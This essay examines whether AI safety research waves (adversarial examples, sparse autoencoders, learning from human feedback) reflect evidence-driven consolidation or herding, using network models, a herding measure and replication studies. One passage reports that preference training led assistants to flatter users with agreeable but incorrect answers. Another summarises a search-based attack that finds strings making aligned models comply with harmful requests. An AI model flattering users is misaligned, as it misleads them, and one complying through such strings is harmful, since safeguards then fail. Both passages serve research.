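In Zollman's simulations, researchers choose between an older option known to work half the time and a newer one that could be slightly better or slightly worse. The newer one actually works 50.1% of the time. The researchers repeatedly use whichever option they currently think is better and share their results with the colleagues they are linked to. They learn nothing from using the older option, since they already know its success rate. If an unlucky run of results convinces everyone that the newer option is worse, nobody tests it again and the mistake becomes permanent. In a group where everyone sees every result, one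 unlucky run can do this at once. In a sparsely connected group, somebody is more likely not to see those results and to keep testing. Sparse groups took longer to agree but were right more often.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations at least 10,000 times for each of many settings, with success rates for the better option between 50.1% and 70% and groups of 4 to 100. Fewer links improved accuracy only when the group was small, each batch of data was small and the two options were almost equally good. In easier conditions, fewer links only slowed the group down.

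Some questions in AI safety are probably this hard. Nobody can yet observe which research agenda will do most to make a far more capable system safe, so the evidence for each is weak and indirect. Fast sharing should help with much easier questions, such as which of two filters blocks more jailbreaks.

Medical researchers gave up too early on the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) describes how they once debated whether acid or bacteria was the cause. An influential 1954 study convinced them that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and the acid theory prevailed until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall overturned it in the 1980s.

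Wu and O'Connor review several factors that can stop researchers from abandoning a minority view before it has been tested, including stubbornness and mild confirmation bias. Nearly all of these factors also delay agreement when the majority is right. Wu and O'Connor think the most practical measures are for funders to coordinate research topics, for companies to share their research, and for the field to promote the work of scholars who tend to be overlooked. In one set of models, a small group that read everyone else's results but kept its own private reached the truth more often than the rest of the community. Only the group that withheld its results benefited, which gives outsiders a reason to want AI companies to publish.

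Rewards can also narrow a field even when no one is misled. Klinger and colleagues describe a 2011 model by Daron Acemoglu in which researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and keeping a second-best alternative alive. Everyone would benefit from the alternative if circumstances changed, but those maintaining it would capture only a small part of that benefit, so too few researchers do this work. In a 2016 model by Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani, researchers who over-invest in the most rewarding areas take discoveries from one another. The 91–9 split among Kitcher's prize-seekers arises in a similar way, because each considers their own chance of winning but not how much they reduce everyone else's.

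### One diversity score, two processes

Suppose two fields each have 100 researchers, split evenly between agendas A and B. In the first field, teams test both agendas, publish everything and switch agendas as evidence accumulates. In the second, a few people switch for weak reasons and the rest follow them.

| Year | Researchers on the larger agenda, both fields | Effective number of topics, both fields |
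|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 75 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 95 | 1.1 |

Other indices based on the agendas' shares would also be the same for both fields. Yet the first field has almost certainly found the better agenda, while the second may well have a one in four chance of being on the worse one. In their 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people who can see all the earlier signals also end up behaving alike, but on the right choice. Klinger and colleagues' finding that the diversity of AI research stagnated is therefore compatible with either process.

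Financial economists have tried to measure herding more directly. In 1992, Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny introduced a measure of whether fund managers tend to buy or sell the same shares at the same time. It can be adapted to research topics:

H = |b − p| − AF

Among the researchers who changed how much they work on a topic in a given year, b is the share who increased it. The average of b across all topics is p, so subtracting p from b removes the effect of field-wide growth. The adjustment factor, AF, is the average gap between b and p that would arise by chance under a null model in which everyone chose independently.

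For example, suppose 100 researchers changed how much they work on a topic, 70 of them increased it, and the average share who increased their work is 50% across all topics. The gap is 0.20. Chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.04 with 100 researchers, so H is 0.16. If seven out of ten researchers had increased their work, the gap would still be 0.20, but chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.12, so H would be 0.08. If everyone chose independently and had the same probability of increasing their work on every topic, H would average zero across many topics.

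The measure can report herding when people make the same choice without influencing one another. Suppose a company releases a tool that makes one topic much easier to study, and 70 of 100 researchers separately decide to work more on that topic. H is again 0.16, although nobody herded. Private evidence has the same effect. If 100 researchers each had a signal that was right 70% of the time, and chose without seeing one another's choices, about 70 would pick the better agenda and the measure would report herding.

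AI safety would suffer badly from this problem, because a new model or method reaches nearly everyone in the field within days. Most of the field's growth also comes from newcomers, who have no earlier work to measure a change against. Research also differs from finance in that its topics have no prices to carry information. Romano, in *Informational cascades in financial economics*, observes that one might expect the information in market prices to eliminate herding, although some theoretical studies show how cascades can form in markets anyway.

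### Signs that could separate consolidation from herding

The models do suggest differences to look for in a topic's history, though no single one would settle the matter.

| Sign | Expected with consolidation | Expected with herding |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of the evidence | Many separate tests favoured the topic | Most of the support goes back to a few early results |
| Variety of methods | Different methods give the same answer | Most papers rely on one method |
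| Reaction to a negative result | Researchers respond in proportion to its strength | Many leave over a weak result, or few respond to a strong one |
| Timing of entry | People join after strong results appear | People join after others do, with little new evidence |
| Return on the latest papers | New papers add about as much as they would elsewhere | New papers add less, but people keep joining |

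The number of researchers on a topic is a poor measure of how much independent evidence supports it. In the worked cascade, 100 researchers may be on agenda A when the only public evidence is the first two choices, which give odds of about 3 to 1 in favor of A. Ten researchers who pooled their signals and found seven for A and three for B would have odds of about 30 to 1. Judging independence requires tracing researchers' stated reasons for joining a topic back to the original experiments and checking how many separate teams and datasets were involved.

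Agreement between communities that don't follow each other's work is stronger evidence for an agenda than agreement within one community. If a cascade forms separately in each of two such communities and both settle on the same agenda, the chance that it is the worse one is about 10%, compared with 25% for a single community. This holds only if the communities are really separate, so two groups that both took their lead from the same famous paper count as one.

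Papers from separate teams can share a flaw if they use the same method. If a method has a 30% chance of pointing everyone who uses it to the wrong agenda, there is a 30% chance that 100 papers using it will all be wrong. The 1954 ulcer study examined samples from more than 1,000 patients, but it used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly, so it needed a different stain rather than more patients. Relying on one method is not always a sign of herding, though, because sometimes only one method works.

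A field's reaction to bad news can show how much evidence it had. Suppose a cascade has begun on agenda A, and then a public result that is right 70% of the time favours agenda B. The odds that A is the better agenda fall from 3 to 1 to 1.3 to 1, so the next researcher whose own signal favours B will switch. This is true even if 98 more people joined A before the result, because their choices added no information. If the field had instead pooled 100 signals, 70 of them in favour of A, one such result would not lead anyone to switch.

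People who herd for jobs, grants or approval react differently. Bikhchandani and colleagues (1992) explain that conformity based on rewards and punishments becomes harder to break as more people join, whereas a cascade stays fragile. Herding can therefore lead researchers to abandon a topic over a weak result or to stay with it despite a strong one. Leaving in large numbers is reasonable if the result is decisive, so the strength of the result has to be judged separately.

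Timing is easier to measure than motives. In a cascade, more people join a topic without new evidence for it, so entry should track earlier entry more closely than it tracks results. But a paper may appear a year or more after its authors chose the topic, which can make people who responded to evidence look as if they were following others. Researchers at AI companies may also see unpublished experiments and enter a topic first, in which case outsiders who follow them are imitating people with good information.

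Finally, the latest papers can show whether a topic has become crowded. In Kitcher's model, researchers are best divided between two methods when an extra researcher would add the same amount to either. Citations are a poor measure of what a new paper adds, because a large topic has more authors to cite it. Specialists could instead read a random sample of recent papers, with the authors' names hidden, and judge how much each one changes the answer to its question. Low returns would show that researchers should move to other topics, but not how the crowd formed. Even a topic chosen on excellent evidence will eventually run out of good questions, so the more telling evidence is whether researchers keep joining it after that.

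## Three research waves as test cases

Adversarial examples, mechanistic interpretability and learning from human feedback each attracted many researchers within a few years. We can use their histories to test the signs that should distinguish consolidation from herding, such as when researchers entered the area and how they reacted to discouraging results.

Yearly figures for two of the three waves come from a 2026 history of AI safety. Its author compiled 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, each with a primary source, covering 129 people and organisations and 18 research directions. Events include grants, milestone papers and the founding of organisations. The author warns that event counts reflect the effort put into collecting them. Events from 2024 and 2025 came from live sources in far more detail than those from before 2015, so recent years would look busier even if activity had not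 grown.

The author tracked research itself by searching the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers for phrases tied to 23 directions. A separate search combined many safety phrases in one query to count each paper only once.

| Year | All safety papers | Mechanistic interpretability | Learning from human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 34 | – |
| 2021 | 351 | 69 | 25 |
| 2022 | 427 | 81 | 43 |
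| 2023 | 890 | 125 | 275 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 257 | 1,010 |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 657 | 1,777 |

The wording of a search matters a great deal. The interpretability search originally included the bare word "interpretability", which caught papers from all over machine learning, and dropping it cut the count severalfold. The author recommends trusting the shape of each curve more than its height. (The 657 papers from 2025 are unrelated to the 657 interpretability papers in the conference count, which covers eight years.)

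A research wave's growth has to be compared with the growth of the whole field. Between 2021 and 2025, interpretability papers grew 9.5-fold, but safety papers as a whole grew 10.9-fold, so on these figures interpretability did not outgrow the field. Papers on learning from human feedback grew 71-fold, far faster than the field.

### Adversarial examples

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify a picture. Other networks often misclassified the same altered pictures, which suggested a general weakness. Many people checked the result, which required only a trained network.

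Defences had a worse record. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that ICLR had accepted that year, and broke six completely and one partly. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke thirteen more. Researchers had kept producing defences with similar weaknesses after learning how earlier ones failed, which suggests many of the later papers added little. The thirteen were not a random sample, though, and researchers can still learn from a failed defence.

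Adversarial robustness lost its lead at the main conferences to interpretability in 2023, but it did not shrink. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counted 114 safety papers on all subjects from 2019 to 2022 and 101 in 2023. At most 50 of the 2023 papers can have been on adversarial robustness, since interpretability had more. At least 134 of the 298 adversarial robustness papers must therefore date from 2024 or later, compared with at most 114 from 2019 to 2022.

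These figures cover only a small part of the wave, because CSET's largest cluster on adversarial examples alone had 4,406 papers. A wider count suggests interest did level off relative to AI research as a whole. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tracked keywords at five big AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. The number of papers with the keyword "robustness" grew only modestly, while total output grew eightfold.

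In a later summary of the CSET study, co-author Ashwin Acharya says the topic's prestige may have drawn work away from related problems, but he presents this as only one possible reading of the clusters. Testing it would require yearly counts of work on attacks and on ordinary failures, which happen without an attacker. The case for herding would be fairly strong if work on ordinary failures had slowed as attacks became fashionable, and specialists judged that ordinary failures still offered better questions.

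Defenders of the topic can reply that attacks on language models have since given it a new use. A 2023 paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used a search algorithm to find strings of characters that make a model comply with a harmful request. These strings are closely related to the altered pictures, and later researchers have used them to test safeguards. This is good evidence that the topic was worth studying, but little evidence of why people chose it in 2017, when hardly anyone could have had chatbots in mind.

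The evidence for this wave is mixed. Many independent tests confirmed the original weakness, which favours consolidation, but the series of easily broken defences is closer to what herding would produce. The timing of entry doesn't favour either reading. Acharya asks whether the growth came from founding papers or from events such as the Asilomar conference, a 2017 meeting on the future of AI. Growth that rose sharply from about 2017 fits both explanations.

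### Mechanistic interpretability and sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that tries to separate the concepts. It takes a list of numbers, x, that records the model's internal activity at one point, and rebuilds it from a large dictionary of directions, d₁ to dₘ:

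x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

For any given text, most of the z's are 0. A common way to train an SAE is to minimise the following quantity:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity, and the second penalises using too much of the dictionary. Researchers hope each direction will then correspond to one concept that a person can recognise.

Early results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were encouraging. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes how two teams working with small language models found directions for concepts such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. Others soon applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale up SAEs and study their basic science. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of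 Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), from the same team, called SAEs an effective way to discover interpretable features.

DeepMind then publicly released Gemma Scope, a large set of trained SAEs. This made the topic much easier to start working on, so some of the later growth may come from researchers independently taking up a useful tool.

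Evidence that SAEs helped with practical tasks was thinner. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., February 2025) noted that the promising applications each studied a single example in detail, and that some compared SAEs with weak alternatives. It also found surprisingly few published negative results. Thorough testing of a method would normally produce more negative results and more comparisons with strong alternatives.

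Their own tests used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a concept from a model's internal activity. SAEs did best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. The researchers had wanted SAEs to succeed. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* says they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong alternative to compare against.

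In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported a similarly disappointing result. They trained probes to detect harmful user requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, and tested them on jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Ordinary probes that used all of the model's activity were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using one SAE direction could not fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 directions did well on familiar jailbreaks but clearly worse on new ones. Further training the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap.

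An ordinary probe also did worse when given only the SAE's reconstruction of the activity, so the SAE seems to have discarded information needed for the task. This suggests a problem with the representation itself, which is more serious than the failure of one classifier.

Smith and colleagues wrote that these results alone would not have made them change direction. SAEs had also disappointed in three other projects on probing, removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. Given all these results, the team made SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had "somewhat over invested". It kept SAEs for jobs such as finding flaws in datasets, and turned to comparing models before and after training, studying deliberately deceptive models, and interpreting models that reason step by step. This is close to what consolidation predicts, since the team weighed several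 results and reduced its SAE work in proportion to them.

### What happened after the bad news

Other researchers kept working on SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies published up to 12 October 2026. Comparing this review with two narrower counts of mechanistic interpretability shows how much the measured size of the wave depends on the search. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched the Web of Science database, and Khanbayov and Kurban counted conference papers by keyword.

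| Year | arXiv search | Five conferences | Web of Science | Studies in the SAE review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 81 | – | 3 | – |
| 2023 | 125 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| 2024 | 257 | 27 | 23 | 18 |
| 2025 | 657 | 100 | – | 53 |
| 2026 | – | – | – | 66 (to 12 October) |

The arXiv search found about ten times as many papers for 2024 as there were from either the conferences or Web of Science. But output at least doubled that year in all three sources, and the two with figures for 2025 show even faster growth after the negative results came out.

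The arXiv rise in 2025 is poor evidence that researchers ignored the criticism. The search also covers probing, the simple method that had beaten SAEs, so it would still count papers by researchers who had switched from SAEs to probes. It would also count papers about the failures of SAEs. Papers from projects that began before March 2025 would have kept appearing for months.

The SAE review avoids the first problem but has others. It includes 66 studies from 2026, a pace of about 85 a year, up from 53. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a growth curve, because they searched mainly for work from 2024 onwards and dated each study by the version they cited. A 2025 preprint counts as a 2026 study if they cited its 2026 conference version.

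The studies' topics are slightly more informative. The number mainly about designing SAEs fell from 12 in 2025 to 10 in 2026, while the number applying them to speech, images or several media at once rose from 1 to 11. Smith and colleagues had argued for less work on improving the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. The drop in design studies is consistent with researchers taking that advice, but a difference of two studies is too small to support a stronger conclusion.

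Lamsiyah and colleagues reply to the critics that an SAE's worth depends on the task and the method it is compared with. One study that favoured SAEs compared them with a method that used only a model's activity at the last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary method access to the other words, much of the SAEs' advantage disappeared. In a test of steering a model to answer in a chosen language, a simple direction scored 84.5 and an SAE 42.3, but the two acted on different layers of the model. The review recommends ordinary methods when researchers already know which concept they want, and describes SAEs as more promising for discovering concepts that nobody has listed in advance. Most of the negative results concern known concepts, so they largely don't test this use.

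A 2026 result is harder to answer because it casts doubt on the evidence that first attracted researchers to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts fixed at, or held close to, random values. These scored close to fully trained SAEs on a standard interpretability test (0.87 compared with 0.90), on probing (0.69 and 0.72) and on editing a model's knowledge (0.73 and 0.72). If directions barely changed by training score almost as well, a high score cannot show that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses.

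Another test used synthetic data with 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of four leading kinds of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they explained 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. All four mostly found the common features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct a model's activity well and still miss most of the features.

One of the random comparisons is only partly random, because its directions can move as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with something it has learned. In the 2,304 dimensions of the main model tested, two unrelated directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The SAEs in this comparison could therefore have learned a good deal, so the result is clearer evidence against the tests than against SAEs.

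Some researchers have moved to more practical work. Arb Research's entry on *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes applying lightweight tools such as probes to concrete safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole model. Arb estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on this approach. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that turns a model's internal activity directly into readable text, and used it when checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

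Hendrycks blamed the interpretability boom partly on grantmakers. The 2026 history gives some reason to doubt this, because only about $1 million of the $764 million in grants it lists went specifically to interpretability. However, $326 million went to general field-building, including training programmes whose members may choose to work on interpretability. The figures also exclude Anthropic's spending on its own research, so they can't show whether the company's preferences made interpretability popular.

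Early entry into SAE research looks more like herding than the best-documented team's reaction does. Many people joined before anyone had shown a reliable practical benefit, and they relied on measures that partly random SAEs can also pass. But several teams had independently found recognisable concepts, and it can be reasonable to work on a young method with large potential benefits. Nobody has measured how much the latest papers add, and the counts don't show whether the people who stayed had good reasons.

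### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Developers then train the main model to produce answers with high scores.

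Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues used the approach in 2017, before the boom, to train simulated robots and game-playing systems from people's comparisons. Most of the growth in the number of papers came after that year, but the 2026 history records no later event in its reward-modelling direction, so anyone relying on its events would think the topic had died.

The decisive evidence came in 2022, when OpenAI reported in a paper that people preferred the answers of a model trained to follow instructions to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. ChatGPT, which used the same approach, came out that November. The number of papers rose from 43 in 2022 to 275 in 2023. This rise fits consolidation, in which many people join just after a strong result, but it could also be a fashion started by a famous product.

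The 71-fold rise exaggerates how much the work grew, because part of it comes from new vocabulary. The search includes the term "DPO", for direct preference optimisation, which did not exist before 2023, and misses earlier papers that studied the same problem in other words.

DPO is also a sign of variety, because it trains a model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Competing companies have adopted some form of preference training in their products, where a method that made answers worse would have lost them customers. This is unusually strong independent evidence that training on people's preferences makes models more useful.

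Whether training on human preferences makes models safer is a separate question. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. People and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one, so this training can reward sycophancy. Researchers mostly responded by trying to improve the method. That may be a proportionate response to a flaw in a useful method, or a sign that the method had become too well established to drop, and the paper counts are consistent with both explanations.

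The history describes RLHF as absorbed into mainstream AI, and raises the question of who tracks a method's failures once it stops being a safety topic. By 2025, many of the 1,777 papers were probably about making products better. The papers show that researchers settled on a way to train useful assistants, but not that they had good evidence for relying on human feedback to control much more capable systems, whose work people may be unable to judge.

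### Spotting a surge early

Khanbayov and Kurban studied 80,814 AI conference papers and found that many topics stay small for years and then surge within one to three years. For example, the number of papers with a keyword about language models rose from fewer than 340 per year before 2023 to 3,720 in 2025.

The study contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which grew steadily from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, an 8.7-fold rise. The conferences grew 8.1-fold over the same period, so reinforcement learning's share of papers barely changed, from 5.6% to 6.1%. That stable share does not reveal the RLHF boom in the second half of the period.

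Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to predict surges. Their test flags a topic if it first reached three papers a year within the past three years, grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the past two years, appeared at three or more of the five conferences, and had between 5 and 300 papers. They applied the test to 223 topics as of 2022 and counted a surge if a topic's yearly papers at least tripled by 2025. Of the 71 topics flagged, 19 (27%) surged. The test missed 11 other surges. Choosing 71 topics at random would have caught about ten of the 30 surges.

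Tripling is a low bar in this period. The conferences published 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic could triple its paper count by raising its share of papers by about a third. The researchers also based their criteria on five past surges, one of them a graphics technique that emerged at these conferences only in 2024. They set the thresholds using data up to 2021, but they chose what to measure with hindsight.

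Interpretability was among the surges the test missed. Papers on it grew 4.4-fold, but the keyword had appeared too early to count as new. The narrower term "mechanistic interpretability" passed the test in 2025, and the study suggests it could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027.

Khanbayov and Kurban then recommend that researchers choose topics that are new, growing fast, present at several conferences and based on clear founding papers. Only the last condition concerns the research itself. A researcher who followed the other three would join a topic because others had, and if enough did, the forecasts would come true regardless of the evidence for the topics.

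Surges also end. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (Kang and Evans, 2023) looks for warning signs in 28,504 subfields of biomedicine, with nearly 1.9 million papers. Ideas were more likely to lose popularity suddenly if they had spread little beyond the social and scientific circle that first promoted them. RLHF has clearly spread far beyond the people who started it. For SAEs, a similar measure would show how much of the interest comes from researchers with no connection to the early teams.

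### Independent teams and reliable findings

The test for herding depends heavily on how independent the evidence is, and the best large study of whether independence matters comes from biology. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) compared 51,292 published claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular gene with results from a programme that used robots to test thousands of drugs on human cells. They counted a claim as replicated if the programme's results went in the same direction.

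Overall, 55.6% of the claims replicated, compared with 50.3% expected by chance. Most claims had appeared in only one paper. To study the effect of communities, the researchers took 2,493 claims that several papers supported and that showed a consistent effect in the robots' experiments. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how centralised each community was. The coefficient is high here if a few people wrote most of the papers about a claim.

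The odds of replication for claims from the most centralised communities were 0.36 times those for claims from the least centralised. At that ratio, if a claim from the least centralised communities had a 75% chance of replicating, one from the most centralised would have a 52% chance. Claims also replicated more often if the supporting papers had different authors, used different methods or cited different earlier work. A claim with wide support from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

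Two findings about the same drug and gene agreed 98.9% of the time if their papers shared an author and 88.9% of the time if they did not. The extra agreement could come from shared habits or from researchers' reluctance to contradict themselves.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that centralisation causes unreliable results. For example, a real effect may be easier to find and so attract more separate teams. Danchev and colleagues partly addressed this by adjusting for how much each effect varied between experimental conditions. AI safety also has no equivalent of the robotic experiments for checking which claims are true.

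Their measure of independence still works on AI safety papers. It is 1 minus the average Jaccard index of the author lists (shared authors divided by total distinct authors) across all pairs of papers. For example, the four projects behind the DeepMind team's loss of confidence in SAEs have an independence score of 0.95. The team's own report has eight authors and Kantamneni's paper has five, with two in common, so their overlap is 2/11. The study of removing knowledge has three authors, one of whom is also on the DeepMind report, so that overlap is 1/10. The other four pairs have no authors in common.

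That score overstates the strength of the evidence. Members of one team worked on three of the four projects, and all four tested models from Google's Gemma family, so a problem specific to those models could have affected every result. But this team had helped build the case for SAEs and had good reason to want them to work. Korznikov and colleagues, a separate group, have since found similar weaknesses in a Llama model.
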